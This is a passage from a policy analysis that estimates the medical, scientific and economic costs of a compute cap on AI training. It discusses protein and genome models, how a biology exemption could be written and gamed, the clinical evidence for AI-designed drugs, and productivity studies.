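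Scale and performance are only loosely linked. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) cites an analysis by Lourie and colleagues of 46 downstream tasks, in which only 39% improved predictably with scale. On the others, performance rose and fell, got worse or showed no trend. According to the paper, there was no known comprehensive study of how the amount of training data affects predictions of protein fitness, meaning how well a mutated protein still works.

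Evo 2 allows a partial check, because Brixi and colleagues trained it in several sizes. The 40-billion-weight version used about 24 times the compute of the 7-billion one. It was more sensitive to deletions in two classes of small RNA genes, and its scores tracked the decay rates of human messenger RNA more closely. On protein mutations, where laboratories have measured the effects of thousands of single changes, Evo 2 was only competitive with the best protein language models of its type. The comparison is imperfect because Evo 2 has to learn about proteins indirectly from DNA, but it doesn't suggest that compute alone improves predictions about protein mutations.

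Epoch AI, whose earlier work stressed scale, now thinks the main limit on biological AI is the quantity and quality of data. Its *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, written soon after the 2023 American executive order on AI, put the stock of protein sequences at about 7 billion, roughly ten times what the leading models had used. Biohub has since trained ESMC on about 2.8 billion. Sequencing adds more every year, but the stock is now perhaps only two or three times what a leading model uses. The shortage is worse for experimentally determined protein structures, the main training data for structure predictors. The Protein Data Bank held about 213,000 entries and was growing by 6.5% a year, so it would take eleven years to double, regardless of any limits on compute.

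Better design can also substitute for compute. Before training the first Evo, its developers trained more than 300 small models and found that transformers scale poorly on DNA read one letter at a time, so they used a different architecture (Arc Institute, *Evo*). More inference helps too. Brixi and colleagues had Evo 2 write mouse DNA with a chosen pattern of open and closed regions, generating many short continuations at each step and keeping only the most promising. With 30 or more continuations per step, the designs scored around 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and quality rose steadily with the amount of computation. But the scores came from two other AI models, and nobody had tested these designs in cells.

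The most striking laboratory result of 2026 from a specialized tool came from a model trained well below 10^24. Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organization, used ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36 to 88% of the compact designs bound, depending on the target, as did 15 to 29% of the antibody-like designs. ESMFold2 runs on the ESMC 6B model, which was trained with less than a quarter of the compute used for the largest ESM3. These are the developer's own numbers, and a protein that binds its target is still far from being a drug. Still, a cap at 10^24 would have allowed this work, with permission, and I expect specialized biology would lose little in the first few years. Genome models are the most likely exception.

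### General-purpose models in the laboratory

Nearly all the good general-purpose models, which can plan experiments, read papers and run other software, took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review the models' laboratory work in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The early demonstrations used GPT-4. Coscientist, a system built around it, designed palladium-catalyzed cross-couplings, a standard way of joining carbon atoms in drug synthesis, then ran and improved them on automated equipment. ChemCrow, which connected GPT-4 to specialist chemistry software and a robotic platform, also carried out syntheses. GPT-4 took about 20 times the compute that MIRI would allow. If training efficiency tripled every year, it would be 2.7 years before anyone could legally train its equal. Under a freeze, nobody would need to train one because existing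 models would stay available.

In one recent benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini, set to its highest reasoning effort, wrote control scripts for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA with the expected sequences in three laboratory experiments. OpenAI hasn't released o4-mini's training compute, but a reasonable guess is about 5 × 10^24, the same order as gpt-oss-120B. Anthropic's Claude autonomously designed protein binders that worked in laboratory tests. Its training compute is undisclosed and probably well above 10^25. Junior researchers successfully edited genes with CRISPR-GPT, a set of cooperating language-model agents that helped them plan the experiment and choose the guide RNA.

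Almost all of these are demonstrations without a control group, so they can't show how much the model added. The best controlled evidence is less favorable. In a randomized study of 153 novices, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve their completion of a set of laboratory tasks, although it helped them get somewhat further through the steps. On computer-based biology tasks, a 2026 study found that novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Chan and colleagues conclude that the models help mainly with digital work. Both studies tested novices, and trained scientists, who already have the manual skills, may gain more from better planning. Robots could also narrow the gap between digital and laboratory gains. One system that joins language-model agents to a two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people do by hand.

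A model's contribution to a real discovery can be smaller than it appears. If a research group worked on a problem for years and then gave its findings to a model that helped finish the job, the group would probably have made the discovery without the model, only later. An estimate of what a cap would lose should count the time the model saved, which could be anything from weeks to years, rather than the whole discovery. The same caution applies to the binders that Claude designed, because researchers can also produce working binders with ESMFold2.

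General-purpose models may matter most for running the specialized ones. Many biological tools need a user who can write scripts, prepare the input correctly and judge the output, and plenty of biologists can't do all three. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, reports that in early tests agents could already choose between several biological tools and operate them. The Forum is concerned about misuse, but the same ability would let a small hospital laboratory use ESMFold2 without hiring a programmer. If training were capped, the specialized tools would keep improving, while the general-purpose models that run them would stay for some years at the level they had reached when the cap began. How much would be lost depends on whether today's agents can already run the tools well enough, and for routine jobs they may.

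### Writing an exemption for medicine

MIRI's draft mentions medical technology as a possible exemption but doesn't define it. The closest precedent for a definition is the American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, which was stricter on biology. It told developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data." Epoch AI pointed out that a model could train on every known protein sequence and still avoid the lower threshold if the rest of its data were ordinary text. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically sees about ten trillion tokens, which is enough to include all of those sequences. Galactica, a 2022 science model trained with over 10^23 operations, learned from protein and gene databases but probably wasn't covered by the lower threshold for this reason.

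An exemption would reverse the incentive, and developers would want their models to count as biological. Suppose a treaty exempted "primarily biological" runs up to 10^25 FLOP, and "primarily" meant more than half. A company could train on 51% DNA and 49% text, putting nearly 5 × 10^24 FLOP into a language model. That is about five times the MIRI limit and more than DeepSeek-V3 used. The DNA would be easy to find, since the Evo 2 team has published a dataset of 8.8 trillion letters. At MIRI's price of around a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP, the unneeded DNA training would cost about $5 million. Epoch AI's estimate, in the high millions per 10^24 FLOP, would raise that to tens of millions. A large laboratory could afford either amount.

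A better rule would let an exempt run use any amount of biological data but keep the compute spent on everything else, including text, under the limit for ordinary models. In a 10^25 run with a 10^24 limit, non-biological data could take up at most a tenth of the compute, and a company would gain nothing by padding the run with biological data. The rule would hurt honest projects that mix biology with language. ESM3, for example, accepts keywords describing what a protein should do. The Frontier Model Forum's brief also cites a version of Gemma, Google's open language model, that produced a new hypothesis about cancer cells. Models like that need a lot of text, and they may be among the more useful ones for medicine.

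Inspectors would have to look at the data itself, because the rest of the set-up looks much the same for a biology model as for a language model. Evo 2 reads its input as bytes, as some text models do, and its training software combined parts from general language-model projects. Checking that a file contains only the letters A, C, G and T wouldn't be enough, because a sequence of four of those letters can encode one character of English, so a developer could disguise text as a genome. Inspectors could easily verify data from public archives by comparing them with the originals, but a drug company's private data would be harder to verify, and the company would be unlikely to welcome inspectors from two rival governments reading them.

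Testing the finished model is a useful second check. The Evo 2 team left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, then confirmed that the model predicted such sequences badly. An inspector could run the same test with ordinary prose, which a real DNA model should predict very badly. The inspector would also have to check for disguised text, and could test the model only after training, a weakness MIRI sees in all capability tests. Nor would the results reveal much about what someone might do with the model later. Chan and colleagues describe a team that trained Evo 2 further on the missing kind of data and recovered part of an ability its developers had tried to leave out. An exemption would therefore need conditions on further training, which are hard to enforce once the weights are public.

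Training methods developed for biology could also be used in general-purpose AI. Evo 2's developers created an architecture that, at 40 billion weights, runs up to three times as fast as a well-optimized transformer on very long inputs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, worked on it during a sabbatical. No rule restricted such work, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to get around one. But a treaty that restricts research into better training methods while exempting biology would give general-purpose AI laboratories a reason to start genomics programs and do that research there.

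All these checks depend on training data that shows what a model is for, and a general-purpose model's data doesn't show that. The same training run makes the model a good assistant for an oncologist and a good programmer, so there is no medical portion to exempt. Regulators could let a company train such a model and then sell it only to hospitals, but MIRI fears the model existing at all, so that exemption would give up most of the cap. Even a well-written medical exemption would therefore mostly protect tools in the lower rows of the table above GPT-4, which were losing less to begin with.

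The line between the two kinds is disputed. *The Case for ESM3* argues that a protein model should count as general-purpose under the European Union's AI Act. If a treaty body agreed, it could refuse ESM3's successors the exemption. The most promising compromise is probably to exempt medical post-training of existing general models from the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP and set a higher limit for medical data, under the same rule about text. Hospitals and drug companies could then adapt GPT-4 or its successors much further. Some of that training would probably also improve the model's general reasoning, and negotiators would have to decide how much improvement they could accept.

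## Estimating the medicines delayed or lost

A better design tool shortens the search for a new molecule, but patients benefit only after a developer has tested the molecule in animals and people, won regulatory approval and arranged manufacturing. A training cap would directly slow only the steps where large models help. The medical loss therefore depends on how long each step takes and how much AI has changed it.

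### From a molecule to a pharmacy

Most drug projects start with a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on it, then make and test variants until one is potent enough, lasts long enough in the body and does no obvious harm to animals. This work traditionally takes around six years, according to CNA's *Takeda deepens AI drug discovery push with $1.7 billion Iambic deal*. Three phases of human trials and a regulatory review follow.

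The trial sizes, lengths and pass rates in the table are US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures, taken from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The costs are averages per drug tested, in 2013 dollars, from a 2016 study by the economists Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen. The last column is a judgment based on the evidence in this section.

| Stage | People tested | Typical length | Drugs that move on | Cost per drug tested | Effect of AI so far |
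|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | None | About 6 years | Few | Varies widely | Developers report saving one to four years |
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% | $25 million | Possibly fewer failures |
| Phase 2: signs of benefit | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | $59 million | No clear gain |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% | $255 million | None shown |
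| Regulatory review | None | 6 to 12 months | About 90% | Small | None shown |

At the FDA's rates, of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 70 reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3 and six or seven reach the regulator. The trade group BIO counted trials from 2011 to 2020 and found success rates of 52% in phase 1, 29% in phase 2 and 58% in phase 3, with a similar overall rate of about eight approvals per 100 drugs. In both counts, about two-thirds or more of the drugs that reach phase 2 fail there, often because acting on the drug's target does too little for patients.

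Nearly all the reported time savings come before clinical trials. Insilico Medicine, a drug company that uses generative AI, takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a molecule worth developing, its researchers write in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*. They give the industry average as two and a half to four years. Iambic, an American company that combines AI predictions with automated laboratories, claims to reach trials in under two years instead of six. Both companies sell their methods, and neither compared them with conventional methods on the same targets. The savings are still plausible, since software can reject thousands of molecules that chemists would otherwise have to make.

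Once trials start, their pace depends on how quickly patients' bodies respond. A 52-week trial takes 52 weeks however the company found the drug, and before that the company has to recruit volunteers and make the drug to a consistent standard. If discovery takes six years and everything after it takes seven, cutting discovery to two years would shorten the total from 13 years to nine, or by about 30%.

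The best early evidence that AI also improves a drug's chances in trials came in 2024, when researchers led by the Boston Consulting Group tallied the trial results of AI-discovered molecules. Between 80 and 90% had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. About 40% of a much smaller group had passed phase 2, which was roughly normal. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves predictably in the body, which design software might well help with. At the FDA's pass rates, raising phase 1 success from 70 to 85% would produce about a fifth more approvals, while doubling phase 2 success would double them. Since 2024 the leading candidates have moved into later trials, whose results matter more than the 2024 tally.

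### What the trials have found

Rentosertib is the strongest case of a drug that exists because of AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease with a median survival of three to four years. Insilico used its software to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trials, says nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

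The phase 2a trial compared three dosing regimens with placebo in 71 patients at 22 sites in China, as BiopharmaTrend (2025) reports. After 12 weeks, forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, had risen by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest dose and fallen by 20.3 mL in those on placebo. Adverse events were about equally common in all groups, including placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

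An average gain is striking because approved drugs for this disease only slow the decline. But each group had about 18 patients, the trial lasted three months, and lung measurements vary from day to day, so chance could explain much of the difference. The phase 3 trial should resolve much of this uncertainty. Insilico Medicine (2026) dosed the first patient in September and plans to enroll 320 people at 47 Chinese centers, who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Xu expects approval three to four years after the start if all goes well. The trial registry lists the main results for October 2029, so approval is more realistic in 2030 than in 2029.

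Zasocitinib, a once-daily pill for plaque psoriasis, is much closer to reaching patients. It blocks TYK2, a protein that helps drive inflammation. Takeda, a Japanese drug company, bought it from the American biotech Nimbus for $4 billion and tested it in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 participants in 21 countries. Takeda reports that at week 16, 71% and 69% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% and 13% on placebo and 32% and 30% on apremilast, an older pill. In the first quarter of 2027, the FDA is due to decide whether to approve it.

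Whether AI deserves the credit is disputed. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds against a target researchers already knew, using machine learning and physics-based simulation, which calculates from the forces between atoms how tightly a molecule will bind to its target. Nimbus's research president, Peter Tummino, has said he wouldn't call a compound identified in 2020 the first approved AI drug. According to BioPharma Dive, the company had been working on a TYK2 inhibitor for a decade by the time its phase 2 trial succeeded, so although software may have improved the molecule, the project was not fast.

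The two most advanced AI-assisted drugs would still exist under any proposed cap, because neither depended on a model that the cap would forbid. Nimbus had its compound in 2020, and the FDA gave rentosertib orphan drug status, a designation for rare diseases, in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4.

The companies with the newest tools have less clinical evidence. Alphabet launched Isomorphic Labs, its drug-design company, in 2021 as an offshoot of Google DeepMind. In February 2026 the company announced a design system that, in its own tests, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how unfamiliar drug-like molecules bind to proteins. The Pharma Letter's 2026 profile, *Isomorphic Labs*, reports that the company had not yet given a drug to anyone but expected to begin human testing by the end of the year. When the company raised another $5 billion in November,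 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, still spoke of "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). That brought its outside funding to about $7.7 billion, so lack of money is an unlikely reason for the wait.

Generate Biomedicines is testing an antibody for severe asthma, which it says it "optimized using AI," in two phase 3 trials with a planned 786 people each. The main results are expected in late 2028 or early 2029. Iambic has promising early data on a cancer drug. AIAIAI.FYI lists one earlier candidate that was dropped in phase 1 and another that failed phase 2a. Few AI drug companies have begun clinical trials, and fewer have shown that their drug is better than its competitors, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda inks $1.7B AI drug discovery deal with Iambic Therapeutics*. As of mid-November 2026, the FDA had approved no drug discovered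 or designed by AI.

Antibiotics are a popular example of what AI could do for medicine, because resistant infections are spreading and few companies look for new drugs. In August 2025 a group led by James Collins at MIT reported that generative models had designed two new compounds, one active against drug-resistant gonorrhea and the other against MRSA, a resistant staph infection. Both worked in mice. Human trials would normally come several years later, and even an effective drug may fail commercially, because doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve and sales are low. Better design software wouldn't have saved the American company Achaogen, which filed for bankruptcy in 2019, less than a year after the FDA approved its antibiotic.

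### A formula for the delay

Suppose a cap delays some of the drugs that would otherwise reach patients in a given year. The health lost from that year's drugs is roughly:

Health lost = approvals per year × share that depends on models above the cap × health gained per drug per year × years of delay

This section measures the benefits of drugs in healthy life-years, each equal to one year of life in full health. A drug that extends a patient's life by a year in full health adds one, and a drug that reduces the burden of a patient's condition by a tenth of full health for a year adds 0.1. The estimate assumes 50 new drugs a year, about the number the FDA has approved annually in recent years. The global number is higher because some drugs reach other countries first or never reach the United States, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about the other inputs.

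The health gained per drug varies widely, as the two drugs above show. About 5 million people have idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, by Insilico's figure, and survival is so short that about a million must fall ill each year to keep that number steady. If we assume that a new drug would reach one in ten of these new patients and extend each life by a year, it would add 100,000 healthy life-years for each year on the market, ignoring the burden of living with the disease.

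Psoriasis affects far more people but rarely kills them. Suppose 1% of the roughly 56 million people with the plaque form took zasocitinib. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of over 35% of patients, more than 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, an older TYK2 pill. About 21 more patients in every 100 would therefore have clear skin than with Sotyktu. If we also assume that clear skin is worth a tenth of a healthy year, the drug adds about 12,000 healthy life-years a year.

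Even that could be too high, because the loss from a delayed drug is only its advantage over what doctors would otherwise prescribe. According to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data on $4B psoriasis bet* (2026), Johnson & Johnson's Icotyde, which the FDA recently approved, completely cleared the skin of up to 32% of patients in its trials, compared with 25% and 33% in zasocitinib's two main trials. Comparisons across trials are unreliable, but if zasocitinib had never existed, many patients could have taken Icotyde instead.

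The top of the range comes from the economist Frank Lichtenberg, who estimated in 2019 that drugs launched after 1981 saved nearly 150 million life-years in 22 countries in 2013. If there were about a thousand such drugs, each saved about 150,000 life-years on average that year. He compared diseases and countries that had more drug launches with those that had fewer, so he may have credited drugs with gains that came from better care in general. The calculation below uses 10,000, 50,000 and 150,000 healthy life-years per drug per year.

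If a drug needs a model of a certain ability, a cap delays the drug by the capability lag worked out earlier. Over a ten-year freeze at 10^24 FLOP, with frontier compute growing fivefold a year, that lag averages 3.3 years if methods improve 16-fold a year, 4.2 years if they improve sixfold and 5 years if threefold. If better models would only have sped up a project that chemists could finish anyway, the delay is the time they would have saved, perhaps a year. The cases use delays of one, four and five years.

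Nobody has measured what share of drugs a cap would affect. It would not affect the two leading drugs and would probably affect few of the others already in trials, because the specialized design tools mostly fit under the cap. The share could rise if general-purpose models learn to choose targets and run research programs. The three cases use shares of 1%, 10% and 50%. A higher share would be reasonable under a hardwired pause, which would also phase out the training chips that specialized tools need. Doubling the share doubles the loss.

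| Input | Low | Middle | High | Middle answer if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals per year | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 million |
| Share that depends on models above the cap (assumed) | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100,000 to 5 million |
| Healthy life-years per drug per year | 10,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 to 3 million |
| Years of delay | 1 | 4 | 5 | 250,000 to 1.25 million |
| **Loss from one year's drugs** | **5,000** | **1 million** | **18.75 million** | |
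| **Loss from a ten-year cap** | **50,000** | **10 million** | **187.5 million** | |

If we also assume that a life saved is worth 25 healthy life-years, the ten-year totals equal about 2,000, 400,000 and 7.5 million lives. The high case is 3,750 times the low one. The share of drugs that depend on large models accounts for a factor of 50 and the health gained per drug for a factor of 15. The delay, which negotiators can influence by choosing a threshold, accounts for only a factor of five. Better evidence on the share would therefore improve the estimate most.

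Patients would lose very little in the first years of a cap, although the ten-year total counts each year's drugs equally. A drug that researchers began to look for in 2027 with a better model might take a year or two to find and, at zasocitinib's pace, another seven to reach the market. A cap that began in 2027 would therefore start to harm patients in the mid-2030s, and much of the loss would fall after a ten-year cap had ended. Most of the drugs would eventually arrive, but too late for the patients who had died waiting for them.

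### If AI could do the research itself

These cases assume that medicine will keep producing about 50 new drugs a year. The strongest argument for a much larger loss is that AI would raise that number. There are only tens of thousands of leading biomedical researchers, and many useful problems have nobody working on them. If a model could do everything those researchers do, companies could run hundreds of millions of copies, thousands of times the present effort. Cures that people expect in 2200 might then arrive within a few years of such a model. Claims that a pause would cause hundreds of millions of deaths depend on something like this speedup, because delaying drugs at today's approval rate couldn't cause that many.

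To test the argument with the formula, suppose approvals rise tenfold to 500 a year, 90% of them depend on models above the cap, each adds 150,000 healthy life-years a year, and the delay is five years. Delaying one year's drugs would then lose about 340 million healthy life-years, and a ten-year cap would lose about 3.4 billion, equivalent to 135 million lives. After a decade at this rate, the new drugs would add 750 million healthy life-years a year. The Global Burden of Disease study put the world's total loss from disease and injury at about 2.9 billion healthy life-years in 2021, so the drugs would have to remove more than a quarter of it. That is conceivable, but they would need to reach many people who don't get the cheap medicines that already exist.

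The usual reply is that drug development is limited by laboratories and trials. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, and the FDA authorized it in December. Almost all the intervening time went on testing and manufacturing, so a thousand times as many designers would have saved a few days at most.

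This reply is weaker than it looks if trials add only a fixed wait. Suppose testing always takes seven years. A cure that researchers find in 2035 then reaches patients in 2042. If a cap postpones the discovery to 2040, the cure reaches patients in 2047, still five years later.

The reply is much stronger if trials limit how many drugs can be approved. At the FDA's pass rate for phase 3, 50 approvals a year require about 180 drugs in that phase, and 500 would require about 1,800. If each drug needed as many people as Takeda's two main trials, phase 3 alone would require more than 3 million volunteers a year, ten times the number the same calculation gives for today. Extra candidates would have to wait for patients, trial sites and doctors, and delaying the discovery of a drug that would have waited anyway would do much less harm.

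AI might shorten the queue for clinical trials by choosing better drugs. If 90% of drugs passed phase 3 instead of 25 to 30%, 500 approvals would need about a million volunteers a year instead of 3 million. That is still about three times the present number. Doubling phase 2 success would double approvals for the same number of drugs entering trials. But it would also double the number of phase 3 trials, so clinical spending per approval would fall by only about a quarter, based on the costs in the table.

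AI might even predict a drug's effects so reliably that regulators would accept smaller trials or none. But they would first need evidence that the predictions matched what happened in people, and collecting it would take many trials. Policy also causes some of the delay. Moderna's vaccine was authorized in under a year partly because governments paid for manufacturing in advance and let the trial phases overlap. Governments could do the same for other drugs without any new AI, and they would have good reason to under a cap.

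So far the evidence from trials favors the bottleneck reply. Five years after its launch, Isomorphic Labs was still preparing its first trial, despite having billions of dollars and, by its own account, the most accurate design tools available. Rentosertib, whose target and molecule both came from AI, is going through an ordinary year-long placebo trial. No AI-designed drug has been shown to get through trials faster than other drugs.

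That evidence comes from specialized software, though, and the research-labor argument is about models that don't exist yet. The evidence supports an estimate between the low and middle cases for drugs that researchers start looking for in the next few years, but supports it less for drugs they start on in the 2030s. The result most likely to move the estimate toward the high case would be a phase 2 success rate well above one in three across dozens of drugs whose targets general-purpose models had chosen, but those trials have barely begun.

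## Estimating the lost scientific and economic productivity

Drug trials can't go faster than patients' bodies respond, but a consultant who finishes a report in half the time can start the next one the same afternoon. Offices would therefore lose productivity gains within a year or two of a cap, long before it delayed any medicine. The loss to the whole economy depends on how much of its work is like the consultant's.

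### From time saved on a task to national output

Economists usually start from a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by roughly the cost saving on those tasks multiplied by their share of all costs. For AI, this becomes:

Gain in output = share of tasks AI can help with × share of time saved on them × labor's share of cost

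Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured the time saved in a randomized trial. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as evaluating a vendor's contract, each with one of 13 language models or none. A task took about 26 minutes on average. At a fixed price per task, people with a model earned 81% more per minute, equivalent to doing the same work in 45% less time. The other two inputs come from a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which AI can help with 19.9% of tasks and labor makes up 57% of their cost.

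0.199 × 0.45 × 0.57 ≈ 0.05

If everyone used AI for every task it could help with, the United States would produce about 5% more with the same workers. Acemoglu estimated a gain of about 0.7% over ten years. He used a time saving of 27%, from early studies of call centers and writing. He also assumed that AI could help with 19.9% of tasks and that firms would find less than a quarter of those worth automating.

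Merali estimates a productivity gain of 19.9% over the next decade because he expects models to keep improving. In his trial, each year of model progress cut the time a task took by 8%. If that continues, workers five years from now will produce 2.75 times as much per hour as they would without AI, and Merali enters this 175% gain into the formula. But the formula requires the share of cost saved, which can't exceed 100%. Work done 2.75 times as fast takes 64% less time, and using 64% gives a productivity gain of about 7%. The 19.9% estimate would be right only if workers spent as many hours on these tasks as before and customers valued every extra report as much as the first.

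The tasks that AI can't help with limit how much it can raise output. In this example, the affected work makes up 0.199 × 0.57, or 11%, of all costs. Even if AI did that work instantly and for free, the other 89% would take as long as before, so output would rise by about 13%.

We can estimate the loss from a cap by assuming that the time AI saves grows along Merali's trend, then comparing the time saved each year with the time saved in the earlier year whose AI the capped world would still be using. The table does this for a freeze at 10^24 FLOP, using the lags worked out earlier.

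| Yearly gain from better methods | Output lost in year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16× | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 6× | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 3× | 0.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| None in the capped world | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.5% |

In the sixfold row, losses over ten years total about 16% of one year's output, or $4.7 trillion if US output stays at $30 trillion a year.

These figures assume that people use AI wherever it helps, which they don't yet do. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites Gallup surveys in which half of US workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily. If use settled at half of the affected tasks, the ten-year loss would be about $2.4 trillion. On the other hand, the formula holds the share of affected tasks at 19.9%, but better models will probably do tasks that today's can't.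 A cap would delay that too, and the table omits this loss.

### What happened when companies adopted AI

Saving time on a task often doesn't get the product to customers any sooner. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity*, Imas gives the example of a developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review the code. Software is the best place to look for this effect because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record almost everything they do.

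He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests (packaged changes submitted for review) they produced within a year. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44 a month instead of 21, an increase of 109%. Part of that increase came from company-wide changes. The researchers' preferred estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is a 46% increase. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adopting AI at 14% and 18%.

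The extra changes looked like real work, since they were larger than before and more often added features or fixed bugs. But each reviewer's load doubled, the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and a larger share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring, though faults can take longer to surface. The company put no limit on what its engineers spent on AI, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

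Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, beyond writing code to releasing software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools made 180% more commits (small saved changes to a program), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (versions ready for users). In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

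The gap between 180% and 30% is what the formula predicts. If writing code is about a third of the work behind a release, and AI makes that third 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, releases rise by roughly 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. A value so far below 1 means that a team needs both in nearly fixed proportions, so more code is of little use without more people to check and ship it. They also found that newer tools take over some of the later steps, which could turn more of the coding gain into releases.

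Profits have moved even less. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents say AI has improved their own productivity, but only 37% report any effect on their company's operating profit, which McKinsey describes as flat. The 2025 figure was 39% as first published, and most of those respondents put the effect below 5%, PPC Land reported.

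People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up. Their estimates were off by 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026). Tools have improved a great deal since then, but this gap is still a reason to discount the eight-in-ten figure.

### What shows up in national statistics

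US labor productivity, or output per hour worked, has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. Syverson (2026) thinks AI was probably not the only initial cause, because the acceleration began when spending on AI was still small. Business formation and job changes had risen during the pandemic, at about the right time to explain the acceleration.

Another measure, total factor productivity, counts the machines and buildings that people work with as well as their hours. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a version from the San Francisco Fed that removes the effect of using workers and equipment more intensively. That version grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew by about 2.5%. Workers can produce more per hour because firms have bought them more equipment, and data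 center spending is part of that. One year of this measure is noisy, but it does not support the idea that the economy has become much more efficient.

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Kansas City Fed, finds that a small set of industries accounts for most of the productivity gains. Industries that use more AI have seen faster growth, but this explains little of the national change. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) is more positive and estimates that AI already has a material effect on official US figures. Much of its case rests on the large contribution of software and software research to growth, but not all of that contribution comes from AI.

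The formula may explain why these studies disagree. If only the 13% of workers who use AI daily had gained the full benefit by the end of 2025, output would have risen by about 0.7% since ChatGPT appeared, or 0.2% a year, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. If the half of workers who had ever used AI at work had gained the same benefit each, the effect would be around 0.8% a year, which should be visible. The actual effect is probably closer to the lower figure, since most people use AI for a few separate tasks.

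Some economists expect a J-curve, in which firms first spend heavily on a new technology and reorganize around it, then see gains later. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, isn't convinced, and says AI is everywhere except in the macroeconomic data (Fortune, 2026). If the J-curve is right, much of the delayed gain comes from existing models, and a freeze would not prevent it. Weak national figures so far therefore don't show whether a cap would be expensive.

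### How much of the gain needs a model above the cap

Every study discussed so far compares working with AI to working without it, but a cap would still leave people with some models. They would lose the extra productivity that better models provide. Merali's trial is the most useful evidence on this because he assigned models at random, so the keenest workers were no more likely to get the best ones.

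Merali found that ten times as much training compute cut task time by about 6%. In an earlier trial with 300 translators, he had found a 12.3% reduction (Merali 2024). The 6% estimate is imprecise (p ≈ 0.31), so chance would often produce one this large even if compute had no effect. It may also be too high, because models trained with more compute tend to use better methods, and a comparison based on compute alone attributes some of the methods' effect to compute.

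Taken at face value, the two figures imply that a worker who moved from a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP to one of the same design trained with 10^24 FLOP would need 18 to 43% more time per task. This loss is smaller than the loss from having no AI, and only a rollback would cause it.

Merali's figures can also be used to check the loss table without the lag. He attributes 56% of yearly progress to compute and 44% to better methods. If a capped world gets only the progress from better methods, and first has to make up a 500-fold gap, it loses about 2.5% of output in year ten, which is between the table's threefold and sixfold rows.

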